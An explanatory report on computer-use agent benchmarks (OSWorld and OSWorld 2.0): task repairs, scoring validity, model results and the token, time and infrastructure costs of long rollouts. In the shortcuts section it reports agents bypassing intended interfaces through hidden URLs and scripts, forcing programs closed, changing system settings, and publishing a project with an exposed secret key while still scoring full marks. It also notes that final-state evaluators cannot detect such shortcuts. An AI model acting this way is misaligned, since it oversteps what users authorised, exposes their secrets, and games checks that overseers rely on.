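With so many separate scripts, mistakes were likely. Xie and colleagues spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before the release in April 2024, but OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and other testers later reported about 300 faults. About ten people spent two months on repairs, and the repaired version came out in July 2025. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains the benchmark, describes it in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025).

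Some tasks had stopped working because they used live websites. One required the agent to export results from speedtest.net as a spreadsheet, but the site had removed that option. The car rental company Budget had added a CAPTCHA, and NBA.com blocked visitors from some countries. XLANG Lab rewrote evaluators to match the new pages, sent some traffic through other IP addresses, and replaced the ticket seller SeatGeek with a similar site.

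Other tasks failed because of timing. In one, the agent must copy a picture from the desktop to the cursor's position in a document. The setup script opens the document in LibreOffice and presses the down key eight times, a hundredth of a second apart, to move the cursor to the ninth line. On a newly started cloud machine, LibreOffice could take a minute to open, and key presses have no effect while it is loading. The cursor would then stay where it was, and an agent that followed the instruction exactly would put the picture in the wrong place and fail. The repaired setup waits for the document to open before it continues.

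Many instructions could reasonably be read in more than one way. "Fill all blank cells" could refer to a whole spreadsheet or only to the table in it, and "green background" doesn't specify the shade. In another task, the user wants to turn off Bluetooth on a machine where it isn't available. An agent could reasonably report success, since Bluetooth is off, or say the task is impossible.

Evaluators had also rejected valid solutions. One task asks the agent to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document. There is an empty line between them, and the result depended on what the agent did with that line, though either choice is fine. Xie and colleagues had also marked a task about changing the background of VS Code as impossible. Agents found an extension that does it, but the original scoring rewarded only those that gave up.

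XLANG Lab writes that it mostly changed the evaluators and edited instructions only when necessary, to keep old and new scores comparable. But according to Epoch AI's review of the benchmark, the July release altered most of the instructions, and XLANG Lab has since altered another 10%. Even if only the evaluators had changed, the scores would not be comparable, because agents can score higher without having improved when a repair makes an impossible task possible.

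The repairs were also meant to change how testers dealt with faulty tasks. XLANG Lab found that testers had little reason to report faults they found, and that some changed the tasks in their own copies, which can raise a score without anyone else knowing. The lab now offers to run other teams' agents itself on cloud machines and lists those results as verified.

### Does it measure graphical computer use?

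A high OSWorld score suggests that an agent is good at clicking through menus and windows. To test this, Epoch AI examined 361 tasks, leaving out eight that need a Google Drive account. One reviewer categorised every task and another checked a random sample.

About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, where a user types commands. One such task is to force a frozen program to close from the command line. In another 30%, the agent can replace much of the intended clicking with typed commands or a Python script. For example, one task is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value of the cell above. A person would probably use the mouse, but a short script can fill all the cells at once, and the result passes evaluation. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python libraries for editing spreadsheets even though its scaffold had no separate tool for running code.

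So an agent that handled the mouse badly could in principle have scored as much as 45%, which was a strong result for a single model in mid-2025. Recent scores are too high for scripts alone to explain. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results by a company that makes computer-use agents, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026. Even if the model used scripts to complete every task that allows them, it must also have completed about three quarters of the others, which requires skill with graphical programs. A lead of a few points is much weaker evidence that one model is better than another at using these programs, because it may simply write better scripts.

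Epoch AI also found that interpreting the instruction was often by far the hardest part of a task. In one presentation task, the agent has to align "the first textbox" on three slides to the right, centre and left respectively. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On two of the slides, the box also belongs to a group, so it is unclear whether the whole group should move. One of Epoch AI's reviewers thought the task was hopelessly ambiguous, while the other guessed the intended answer. Interpreting such instructions is a useful skill because people do give them to assistants, but an agent can lack it and still operate the software perfectly.

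About 10% of the tasks had serious errors even after the repairs. Some of these errors make the evaluator too strict, while others make it too lenient. In a car rental task, the user gives only the dates, but the evaluator also requires noon as the time of day. In another task, the user wants to zoom out "a little bit" from a spreadsheet at 260%, and the evaluator accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%. Because some of the faulty tasks are too easy to pass, the errors don't put a firm ceiling on scores. Still, little room for improvement remains, since the best agent on Yutori's list had reached 90.2%.

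These scores are well above the students' 72.36%, but they don't show that agents use a computer better than a practised person. The students were new to the programs and worked on the tasks before the repairs. The tasks are also short. In an analysis by Abhyankar and colleagues that Epoch AI cites, the median task needs six actions, such as clicks and text entries, and 5% need more than 50.

### The design of OSWorld 2.0

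In June 2026, XLANG Lab and its partners released *OSWorld 2.0*, a successor with 108 much longer tasks. The median task would take a skilled person an estimated 1.6 hours or so, compared with two minutes for the original OSWorld. For the new estimate, two people gave a range for each task, such as two to five hours, and XLANG Lab combined the midpoints. The original median comes from timing people as they worked.

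The programs range from office software to tools for editing video, writing music, designing machine parts and marking up medical scans. A small group of trained annotators created about 90% of the tasks, learning each program from tutorials and then designing the tasks, their files and their scoring. XLANG Lab also had a language model propose tasks, but the proposals often combined unrelated operations and failed to account for other valid solutions.

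#### Copies of websites, and a changing task

The 31 self-hosted websites avoid the problems of the live sites in the original OSWorld. They include copies of an email service, a bank, a team chat program and several application portals. XLANG Lab renamed most of them, partly to keep agents from going to the real sites by mistake. The copy of Gmail, for example, is called MailHub.

Each site stores its starting data in a structured text file, and a browser cookie identifies which agent is visiting, so several agents can use the same site at once without seeing each other's changes. This avoids the shared shopping carts and deleted reviews that complicate WebArena runs.

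In some tasks, messages arrive while the agent is working. In one, the agent fills in a purchase order form for a company, starting by reading the budget and supplier rules the manager has posted in the team chat. Later, the manager grants an exception for a camera. Another message raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and names a different supplier. The agent has to notice each message and correct entries it has already made.

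The agent can also ask a simulated user questions. XLANG Lab uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as this user and gives it a fixed set of facts about the task. In a visa application, for instance, the applicant's bank certificate shows $12,000, but the programme costs $18,000. A careful agent asks for a new certificate before it submits the form.

These features make OSWorld 2.0 more like real work, but they have little weight in the overall score. Only 10 of the 108 tasks have requirements that change, and only 6 test whether the agent asks the user for help. By contrast, 46 require the agent to reconcile information from several sources.

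#### Checkpoints and the two scores

The original OSWorld mostly scored tasks as either 1 or 0. Under that rule, an agent that missed a single detail after 400 steps in OSWorld 2.0 would get the same 0 as one that did nothing, so XLANG Lab divided each task into checkpoints, 27.25 on average. The evaluator tests all of them on the final state, and the agent can satisfy them in any order.

The checkpoints have different weights. Let $w_{ij}$ be the weight of checkpoint $j$ in task $i$, with the weights of each task adding up to 1, and let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the checkpoint passes and 0 if it fails. The task's partial score $p_i$ and its binary result $b_i$ are

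$$p_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,c_{ij}, \qquad b_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_i = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The benchmark reports the average of each over all tasks. The average of $b_i$ is called binary completion.

An agent's partial score can be much higher than the share of tasks it finishes. Suppose a task has 27 checkpoints and the agent has a 95% chance of passing each one, independently of the others. Its partial score would average 95%, but it would finish the whole task only $0.95^{27}$, or about 25%, of the time.

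Programs test most checkpoints by inspecting files and website data. A language model judges the rest, such as whether an edited picture meets the user's requirements, and these checkpoints account for 11.53% of the total score. The judge, also Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers yes-or-no questions rather than choosing a mark itself. On 20 test tasks, its answers matched people's on 98.5% of the checkpoints. Using a model as judge therefore probably adds little error to the average score, though the checkpoints it judges can account for up to half of the score on a single task.

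#### One long task

In the task *OSWorld 2.0* describes in most detail, a researcher wants to claim expenses for a conference and a talk at Stanford. The agent starts with the university's reimbursement rules open in a word processor, and with browser tabs for email, a bank account and the expense system.

One agent took 493 steps to submit an expense claim. It read the rules to find the account code for each type of expense, then went through the receipts in the inbox. One receipt listed $1,846.00 for four nights, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38, and the agent had to pick out the total of $2,353.99. It compared the receipts with the bank records. The claim also required an employee number and a cost centre, which the user hadn't supplied, so the agent found them in an old expense report. It wrote a Python script to put the evidence into three documents, filled in five expense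 lines, attached the documents and submitted the claim.

The agent's partial score was 0.76, but its binary result was 0 because it had entered the wrong location for a daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. An accounts department might well return a claim with these errors, though a 0 seems harsh after so much correct work.

### First results

All the agents worked from screenshots and could take up to 500 steps. The Claude Opus models and GPT-5.5 could make several tool calls per step, while the other models made one.

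| Model | Binary completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% |

Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, so the new tasks are much harder. The partial scores show that the better agents did about half of the work on average. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score, but Opus 4.7 finished more tasks. But a gap of five points is only five or six tasks and could be due to chance.

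Agents finished fewer tasks as the estimated human time increased:

| Estimated human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
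| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of these four models finished any of the 17 longest tasks. That doesn't prove the tasks were beyond the models' ability, because a model that could finish one in ten would still have a fair chance of finishing none of so few. The breakdown also leaves out Opus 4.8, the strongest model. But the decline is similar for the two best models in the table, as one would expect if every extra requirement is another chance to make a mistake.

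Even short tasks can be hard for agents. Of the tasks that people could do in under half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents, and 44% were hard. In one, the agent has to book a hotel room in Paris, but a moving pop-up advertisement covers part of the page. A person would close the pop-up in seconds, but the agent takes a screenshot, works out where the close button is, and clicks after the pop-up has moved.

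### Why the agents failed

Few failures came from an inability to click or write code. In the purchase order task, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet in order but missed a late message approving one purchase. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying data directly and overwrote a row it should have left alone.

Agents also lost details they had found earlier. In the expense claim, they read the correct figures and rules but, hundreds of steps later, failed to enter some of them correctly in the form. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes this to agents often keeping track of a task only in their compressed reasoning. An agent that wrote the requirements in a file and checked them off at the end might avoid some of these errors.

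Agents had a different problem with specialised work, where they got measurements and positions wrong. One task is to rebuild a metal bracket in the design program FreeCAD from an engineering drawing. An agent took 202 steps to produce a bracket that looked right, but the main cylinder had the wrong diameter, and the agent received a partial score of 0.35. In a video task, the agent had to black out every spider in a clip from a computer game. It placed one black box on the wrong side of the picture and made others so large that they hid parts of the background.

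A final check would have revealed many of these mistakes. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing errors, and often stopped too early. XLANG Lab had GPT-5.5 label the runs of four models, including GPT-5.5 itself, and people verified the labels. About 83% of GPT-5.5's runs and 80% of Opus 4.7's ended before the agent had finished or properly checked the work. GPT-5.5 was seriously short of steps or time on only one task, which explains why raising its limit from 150 to 500 steps didn't improve its score.

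The benchmark itself may have caused some of the failures. Under the same labels, 46 of GPT-5.5's 108 runs and 43 of Opus 4.7's were possibly affected by a mismatch between what the agent did and what the environment or the evaluator recorded. One run can have several labels, and most of these runs probably contained real mistakes too. In the visa task, however, Opus 4.7 noticed the missing $6,000, obtained a new certificate and submitted the application, but lost points because of how the evaluator handled the format of its answers. The true completion rates could therefore be somewhat higher than the published ones.

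#### Shortcuts and side effects

GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code, programming interfaces or direct changes to files, rather than the graphical programs, in 71% of its runs. Opus 4.7 did so in 14%. As with the original benchmark, the evaluator checks only the final state, so it can't distinguish a shortcut from the intended work.

GPT-5.5 got full marks on the hotel task this way. After trouble with the pop-up, it read the website's code, found a hidden address that opens the checkout page, and used that instead of the buttons. In another task, the agent has to reach a certain score in a browser game where a dinosaur jumps over obstacles. GPT-5.5 wrote a script that read the game's pixels and pressed the keys. It completed three of the six tasks that involve moving screens, but this doesn't mean it can react to a moving screen in time.

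The user might not mind either shortcut, since the room was selected and the game reached the score. Other actions could do harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got full marks for a programming project even though it had seen a secret access key in the code and published the project without removing the key. XLANG Lab checks separately for this kind of damage, but the results don't reduce the main score. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of 216 runs, for example by forcing programs to close or changing system settings.

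### Newer scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a partial score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. Its closest counterpart in the June results is the 54.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. Comparing it with the 20.6% from June, which measures something different, would make it look as though agents had become more than three times as good in under three months.

Even that comparison is rough, because OpenAI used an August release of the benchmark and only the tasks that work without internet access. XLANG Lab advises against comparing scores from different releases, since changes to the tasks, websites or grading can affect the results. Comparisons within OpenAI's own table are fairer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% there, and Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%, only slightly below GPT-6 Astra.

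OpenAI's announcement omits binary completion, the measure Epoch AI plots in its chart of OSWorld 2.0 results. The highest binary score on Steel's list is 32.0%, for Muse Spark 1.3, although partial scores there exceed 75%. Based on that list, an agent with a partial score of 72.6% probably completes at most a third of the tasks.

AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026) lists a higher score, 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, when every checkpoint must pass. According to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic tested that model with modified tasks and grading. If the 41.7% comes from that test, it isn't comparable with the other scores either.

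| Model | Tasks | Binary completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June release, all 108 tasks | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August release, offline tasks | Not reported | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | August release, offline tasks | Not reported | 70.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | August release, offline tasks | Not reported | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | Not reported |

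Public leaderboards often combine results from different sources. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* includes a score for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that Alibaba published when it released a competing model, Qwen3.8. Steel also mixes developers' own results with those of the benchmark's authors, and it warns readers to check each entry's release, step limit and grader before comparing ranks.

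## What a long rollout costs in tokens and time

In the June 2026 tests of OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score and cost about $72 per task. Coding agents can be far cheaper; in Liu and Han's runs, Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 40 cents per task, even on the hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Long rollouts are expensive mainly because an agent usually rereads its whole history at every step.

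### Why cost grows faster than length

A language model retains nothing from earlier requests, so at each step the scaffold resends the instructions, the tool descriptions and the record of all earlier steps. The provider charges for every token in this prompt as an input token. It charges more per token for output, which is the text the model generates, including its reasoning.

Suppose the first prompt has $P$ tokens and each step adds $a$ tokens to the history. The prompt at step $k$ then has $P + (k-1)a$ tokens, and over $n$ steps the model reads

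$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl(P+(k-1)a\bigr) = nP + a\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the second grows with the square of that number. With $P = 5{,}000$ and $a = 1{,}500$, an agent reads about 0.8 million tokens in 30 steps and 68.8 million in 300 steps, which is 86 times as many.

Both values are realistic. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the descriptions of its computer-use tools alone add about 4,500 tokens to a prompt. In the two cases Liu and Han measured, their coding agents added roughly 650 to 1,300 tokens per step.

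Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 per million input tokens. At that price, the input costs $6.42 for the short rollout and $550 for the long one.

### What prompt caching saves

Prompt caching can avoid most of the $550. *Silent and Costly* (2026) explains that providers store their processing of a prompt and reuse it when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. This works well for agents because each prompt repeats the previous one and adds something at the end. At step 200 of the example, the provider can take 302,000 tokens from the cache and process only 1,500 new ones.

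Storing a token costs slightly more than sending it as ordinary input, and reading it back costs far less. The table applies the standard prices from Anthropic's list and OpenAI's *Flagship models* to the 300-step example.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cache write, per million tokens | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Cache read, per million tokens | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Writing 453,500 tokens | $4.54 | $4.54 |
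| Reading 68.3 million tokens | $13.66 | $27.33 |
| Total input cost with caching | $18.20 | $31.86 |
| Total input cost without caching | $550.20 | $550.20 |

If the model writes 500 of the 1,500 tokens that each step adds, its output costs $6 on top of the input cost, at either provider's rate of $40 per million output tokens.

Caching makes rereading cheap, but the amount of text reread still grows with the number of steps just as it would without caching. With Fable 5.2, the 300-step rollout still costs 29 times as much to read as the 30-step one, and after about 100 steps, total spending on cache reads exceeds total spending on cache writes.

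Real savings have been smaller than the 97% in this example. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured savings of 41% to 80% on long agent tasks with four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Prices explain part of the difference. A cache read still costs a tenth of the input price on most Claude models, but a fortieth on Fable 5.2. At a tenth, the example would cost $59. Shorter rollouts also save less because they involve less rereading.

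A scaffold can lose the savings from caching by changing something early in the prompt. *Parsing the Stream* (2026) compared ways of building the prompt on a task with 60 linked steps. When the scaffold rebuilt the history as one block of text each time, the provider could not reuse any of it, and the run cost $2.06, slightly more than the $2.03 it cost without caching. When the scaffold only added new messages at the end, the cost fell to about $0.37.

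The cache also expires, after 5 minutes with Anthropic's cheaper option and after 30 with OpenAI's. If the agent in the example runs a ten-minute test suite near the end, Anthropic has to store the whole prompt again, which costs about $4.50, compared with 9 cents to read it from the cache. A cache that lasts an hour costs $16 per million tokens to write and would add $2.72 to the cost of the rollout, so it pays for itself if it prevents one such late expiry.

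Some models also cost more per token when the prompt is long. In September 2026, OpenAI charged double for the input and cached tokens in any GPT-6 Astra prompt above 272,000 tokens. The example reaches that length at step 180, and the surcharge raises its input cost with that model from $74 to $120. Anthropic charges the same rate for short and long prompts on most of its recent models.

### What agents lose when the history gets shorter

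A prompt also has to fit into the model's context window, the most text it can process at once. GPT-6 Astra accepts up to 922,000 input tokens, which the example would reach after about 610 steps. Smaller models reach their limits much sooner. Liu and Han gave two Qwen models a window of 131,000 tokens, enough for 85 steps of the example.

One of the three scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent, never summarises its history. With Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of its 45 rollouts on the hardest tasks ended because the context window was full. But the other two scaffolds, which do summarise, also failed most of those tasks, so the full window probably prevented few successes.

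#### Dropping old screenshots

Desktop agents usually save space by dropping old screenshots. *ToolCUA* (2026) keeps the last five and reduces everything earlier to a numbered list of actions. The list may show that the agent opened an invoice at step 12, but the agent no longer has the invoice total unless it wrote the number down.

In *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), keeping two screenshots instead of four cut total input by about a third, but it was the only change that clearly reduced accuracy. When a tool had already returned its result as text, removing the next screenshot had almost no effect on accuracy, though this saved few tokens by itself.

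Dropping old screenshots can reduce the number of input tokens without reducing their cost. If the agent in the example keeps only its last five steps, it reads 3.7 million tokens instead of 68.8 million. But the oldest remaining step changes every time, so the provider can reuse only the first 5,000 tokens and has to process the rest again. With Fable 5.2, the input costs about $18, the same as keeping the full history with caching.

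*Qwen-CUA* (2026) drops screenshots in groups so that the prompt cache keeps working. It allows up to 20, then removes several at once, which leaves the start of the prompt unchanged for a number of steps.

An agent that keeps its full history can be cheaper but less reliable. In *Parsing the Stream*, such an agent succeeded about 74% of the time. A more expensive agent, which saw only a selection of its history, completed all its runs for 55 to 66 cents, depending on how often the scaffold refreshed the selection. The samples were small, but the result is a reason to compare success as well as price.

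#### Summarising the history

The other common method is compaction, in which the model summarises the history and continues from the summary. If the agent in the example did this every 100 steps and started each stretch with a 5,000-token prompt, it would read 23.8 million tokens. With Fable 5.2 and caching, the input would cost about $9, half as much as before, and producing the two summaries would add to that.

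*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested two models with million-token context windows on long agent tasks and found that triggering compaction at different points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens made no meaningful difference to performance. No other strategy consistently beat an ordinary summary, including one that saved the full history to a file the agent could consult.

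Compaction may do less harm in coding tasks than in most others, because much of the agent's progress is saved in the files it has edited. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) tested compaction on coding, web research and office tasks, and found that agents depend less on the summary when the environment holds their progress. An agent that has spent 80 steps searching the web may have only its notes to work from.

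A summary can also mislead the agent even when the facts it records are correct. *CompAct-Bench* describes cases where the summary lost details such as whether a claim was confirmed or only suspected, which checks remained, and where the agent had found a resource. Most failures after compaction came when the agent ran out of budget, not soon after the summary. This is consistent with agents repeating work they had already done, but doesn't prove it.

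The user's rules may disappear too. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* cites work by Wang and colleagues (2026) in which this happened often. A test that measures only whether the agent finishes the task could miss it.

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alternative for its coding agent, Codex, in which the model keeps running notes and can search its earlier history for details the notes leave out, such as why a previous fix failed. This search may add little on tasks like those in current benchmarks, because a saved copy of the history brought no consistent benefit in the compaction study.

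### The bill for OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* reports each model's cost per task with a limit of 500 steps. The table shows that cost multiplied by 108, which is the price of running the benchmark once.

| Model | Calls per step | Cost per task | All 108 tasks | Steps | Tool calls | Output tokens | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | $72.40 | $7,820 | 103 | 482 | 224,000 | 20.6% |
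| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | $33.60 | $3,630 | 161 | 597 | 150,000 | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | $25.50 | $2,750 | 95 | 150 | 37,000 | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | $76.10 | $8,220 | 191 | 191 | 260,000 | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | $35.80 | $3,870 | 318 | 318 | 151,000 | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | $22.30 | $2,410 | 253 | 253 | 186,000 | 8.3% |
| Kimi 2.6 | One | $6.60 | $710 | 179 | 179 | 63,000 | 4.6% |
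| Qwen 3.7-Plus | One | $3.80 | $410 | 174 | 174 | 29,000 | 2.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | One | $2.40 | $260 | 327 | 327 | 71,000 | 4.6% |

Input tokens probably account for most of Opus 4.8's $72 cost. Its 224,000 output tokens would cost only about $9, even at Fable 5.2's rate of $40 per million.

MiniMax M3 was by far the cheapest per completed task, at about $52 compared with $350 for Opus 4.8. But it completed only five tasks, and running it more often might not complete any of the other 103.

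#### The price of one more point

*OSWorld 2.0* argues that each additional point of accuracy takes far more tokens than the last. GPT-5.5 completed around 14% of the tasks with 37,000 output tokens per task, or fewer than 3,000 per point. Each further point up to Opus 4.7's 18.2% took about 27,000 more tokens, and each point from there to Opus 4.8's result took about 33,000. The remaining tasks require an agent to track more details and check more work than the easiest ones, which need little reasoning.

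Output token count is a poor proxy for price here. Opus 4.7 produced four times as many output tokens as GPT-5.5 but cost only a third more. Going from GPT-5.5 to Opus 4.7 added about $170 to the price of a full run for each extra point scored, while going from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 added about $1,750 per point.

That last figure rests on a lead of two or three tasks, which could be due to chance. The comparison is also between different models, so it doesn't show what one model would gain from a larger budget. Newer models may not follow the same curve either. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists partial scores of 79.5% to 89.3% for five recent models on the offline tasks of OSWorld 2.1. The best partial score in June was 54.8%, though the tasks were not the same. Fable 5.2 also costs less per token than its predecessor.

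#### Several actions in one step

An agent filling in a form can click a field, type a name, move to the next field and type an address without looking at the screen in between. If the scaffold lets the model send all four actions at once, the agent rereads its history once instead of four times. In the 300-action example, sending actions in groups of three would take 100 steps and cut the reading from 68.8 million tokens to 22.8 million, even if every action still added 1,500 tokens to the history.

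Batching made the Claude models only slightly cheaper to run, because they also did more work. Opus 4.8 went from 191 steps to 103 but made two and a half times as many tool calls, and its cost fell by only 5%. Its completion rate rose by about two points. Opus 4.7 cost 6% less, and its completion rate rose by four points.

Taking several actions from one screenshot is risky when the screen can change by itself. If a pop-up appears after the first of four actions, the next three may land on the wrong thing before the model gets a new screenshot.

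### How the scaffold changes the bill

The same model can cost several times as much with one scaffold as with another. In their October 2026 study at Shandong University, Liu and Han compared Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost 3.2 times as much per task as OpenCode in the first run and 4 times as much in the second.

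Claude Code's extra spending brought no detectable gain in pass rate. It passed 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode passed 36, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan with Claude Code and 1.36 yuan with OpenCode.

With other models, the gap was much smaller or reversed. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.42 per task in Claude Code and $0.39 in each of the other two scaffolds. HY4-Preview cost the most in mini-SWE-agent, the scaffold that sends the shortest instructions.

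The formula for token growth explains how the scaffold with the shortest instructions can read the most. A scaffold sets the size of the first prompt ($P$), influences how much each step adds ($a$), and affects how many steps the model takes ($n$). Liu and Han's measurements for DeepSeek-V4-Flash give approximate values for all three:

| | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
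| First prompt, $P$ | 17,100 | 1,400 | 7,600 |
| Tokens added per step, $a$ | 1,308 | 1,037 | 1,116 |
| Steps, $n$ | 104 | 141 | 88 |
| Tokens read, by the formula | 8.8 million | 10.4 million | 4.9 million |
| Measured cost per task, in yuan | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.66 |

The totals are rough because the first-prompt sizes come from runs with GLM-5.3-Flash, but they rank the scaffolds in the same order as the measured costs. Claude Code's long instructions account for only about a fifth of its input tokens. The 37 extra steps in mini-SWE-agent add more tokens than its short prompt saves. The costs differ less than the token counts because DeepSeek charges about 3% of the normal input price for a cache read.

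Other comparisons also find that the choice of scaffold affects cost more than success, but they don't agree on which scaffold is cheapest. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with the scaffold Pi and 2.6 million with mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million with every scaffold, though a smaller related model had the most variable cost in Liu and Han's study. *Harness or Model?* (2026) found that a scaffold built to work with many models cost 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as the model developers' own scaffolds, but couldn't confirm this for Anthropic from the bills.

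*Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) tested nine combinations of model and scaffold on 65 tasks on making software faster. Claude Code used 2.8 times as many tokens as OpenCode on average, after weighting tokens by price. Across the nine combinations, spending more was not associated with a better score, and the most expensive combination scored worst.

Cache reads made up 94% of the raw tokens in that study, so a caching fault can easily make a scaffold look wasteful. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes a comparison in which the agents reached their models through an intermediary service. Claude Code got almost none of its input from the cache, while the other scaffolds got 56% to 85% of theirs from it. Connecting Claude Code directly to the provider might have led to a very different price.

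### Where the time goes

Each step of a rollout takes time for the model to read the prompt and write a reply, and for the environment to carry out the action. Many scaffolds then wait for a fixed time before taking the next observation.

*OSWorld 2.0* pauses for 3 seconds after each action to give the screen time to change. Opus 4.7 took 318 actions per task when it issued them one at a time, so the pauses alone added about 16 minutes. With batching, it took 597 actions per task, which would add about 30 minutes if the pause follows every action in a batch. The agents also chose to wait, and these waits made up 14% of all their actions.

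Model time depends largely on how much the model writes. At an assumed speed of 50 tokens per second, Opus 4.7 would take 50 minutes to write its 150,000 output tokens, three times as long as the pauses in the one-action setting. Caching can also shorten the time before a reply begins.

Anthropic's fast mode for Fable 5.2 produces output up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price. OpenAI offers a 30% discount on some models to customers who accept a wait of up to two hours for each reply. The discount suits a large set of independent questions, but an agent can't send its next request until it has the previous reply, so 300 steps would take 25 days in the worst case.

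An agent's actions can take much longer to run in a code repository than on a desktop. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* found that testing, building and automatically checking code took 30% to 58% of GLM-5.3's elapsed time and 30% to 42% of Kimi K3's. If these steps take 58% of the time, a model that is 2.5 times as fast shortens the rollout by only a quarter.

Skipping the tests to save tokens and time would probably be a mistake. In the same study, agents that ran tests after their last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task, controlling for scaffold, programming language and run length. This may be partly because agents only reach a final test when the work is going well.

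Published times often combine the different parts of a rollout. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, for instance, counts reasoning, tool calls, file operations and waiting for replies. The total reflects what a user experiences, but a slow result could come from a slow model, a long test suite or an overloaded provider.

OpenAI has published simulated times for two models on the offline tasks of OSWorld 2.0. GPT-6 Astra, which had the higher partial score, took about 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75. Simulation makes the models easier to compare because it can apply the same response speed to every run, but real runs may take longer if the provider is busy or the virtual machine is slow.

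### What published costs leave out

A published cost per task usually covers only the model's tokens. Artificial Analysis, for example, calculates it from current token prices, including cache writes and discounts. The environment also needs a machine for the whole rollout, even while the model is generating tokens.

At OpenAI's prices, a container with 16 GB of memory costs 48 cents for 20 minutes, or $1.80 for a 75-minute task. That would add only 2.5% to the $72 for Opus 4.8, but 75% to MiniMax M3's $2.40. Desktop tasks need a full virtual machine, whose price may differ. *OSWorld 2.0* ran its virtual machines on Amazon's cloud and sent all web traffic through a paid connection that makes it look like a home user's.

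Testers also pay for rollouts that never appear in the results. Liu and Han discarded early runs with web access, including the 884 rollouts they audited. They also excluded attempts that failed for technical reasons. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* lost 13 attempts because two scaffolds gave the agent a different version of a program from the one the evaluator used. In each attempt, the agent rebuilt part of the project with its version, and the evaluator then crashed.

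Scoring can also require a model. In OSWorld 2.0, the judge and the simulated user both require model calls, which add to the cost. A tester who changes the judge has to pay for its calls again, even if the agent's work stays the same.

People's time is usually the largest omission. Before release, two people worked through every OSWorld 2.0 task. If the tasks took them 1.6 hours on average, matching the estimated median, this check required about 350 hours. The maintainers of FrontierCode's tasks spent more than 6,000 hours on them in total before any rollouts were run.

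## Starting, isolating and resetting the environments

Every rollout needs an environment that starts in the right state, stays up for the whole attempt and is removed afterwards. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon created 3.1 million environments for 122 training runs in two weeks of October 2026. At that scale, a fault that affects one environment in ten thousand occurs about 300 times.

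### The life of one environment

The machine first needs a copy of the image. On Amazon's machines, creating a container took a median of 17.4 seconds when they had to download the image (1.3 to 8.4 GB) and 4.1 seconds when they already had it. In a separate check of 280 tasks, nine ended without a verdict because the system allowed only 120 seconds for downloading and starting.

A container can be running while the software inside it is still loading. In the shop example, the agent might open the checkout page before the database has started, get an error and look for a bug that doesn't exist. Amazon's system therefore hands over a container only after a small program inside it has answered a test request.

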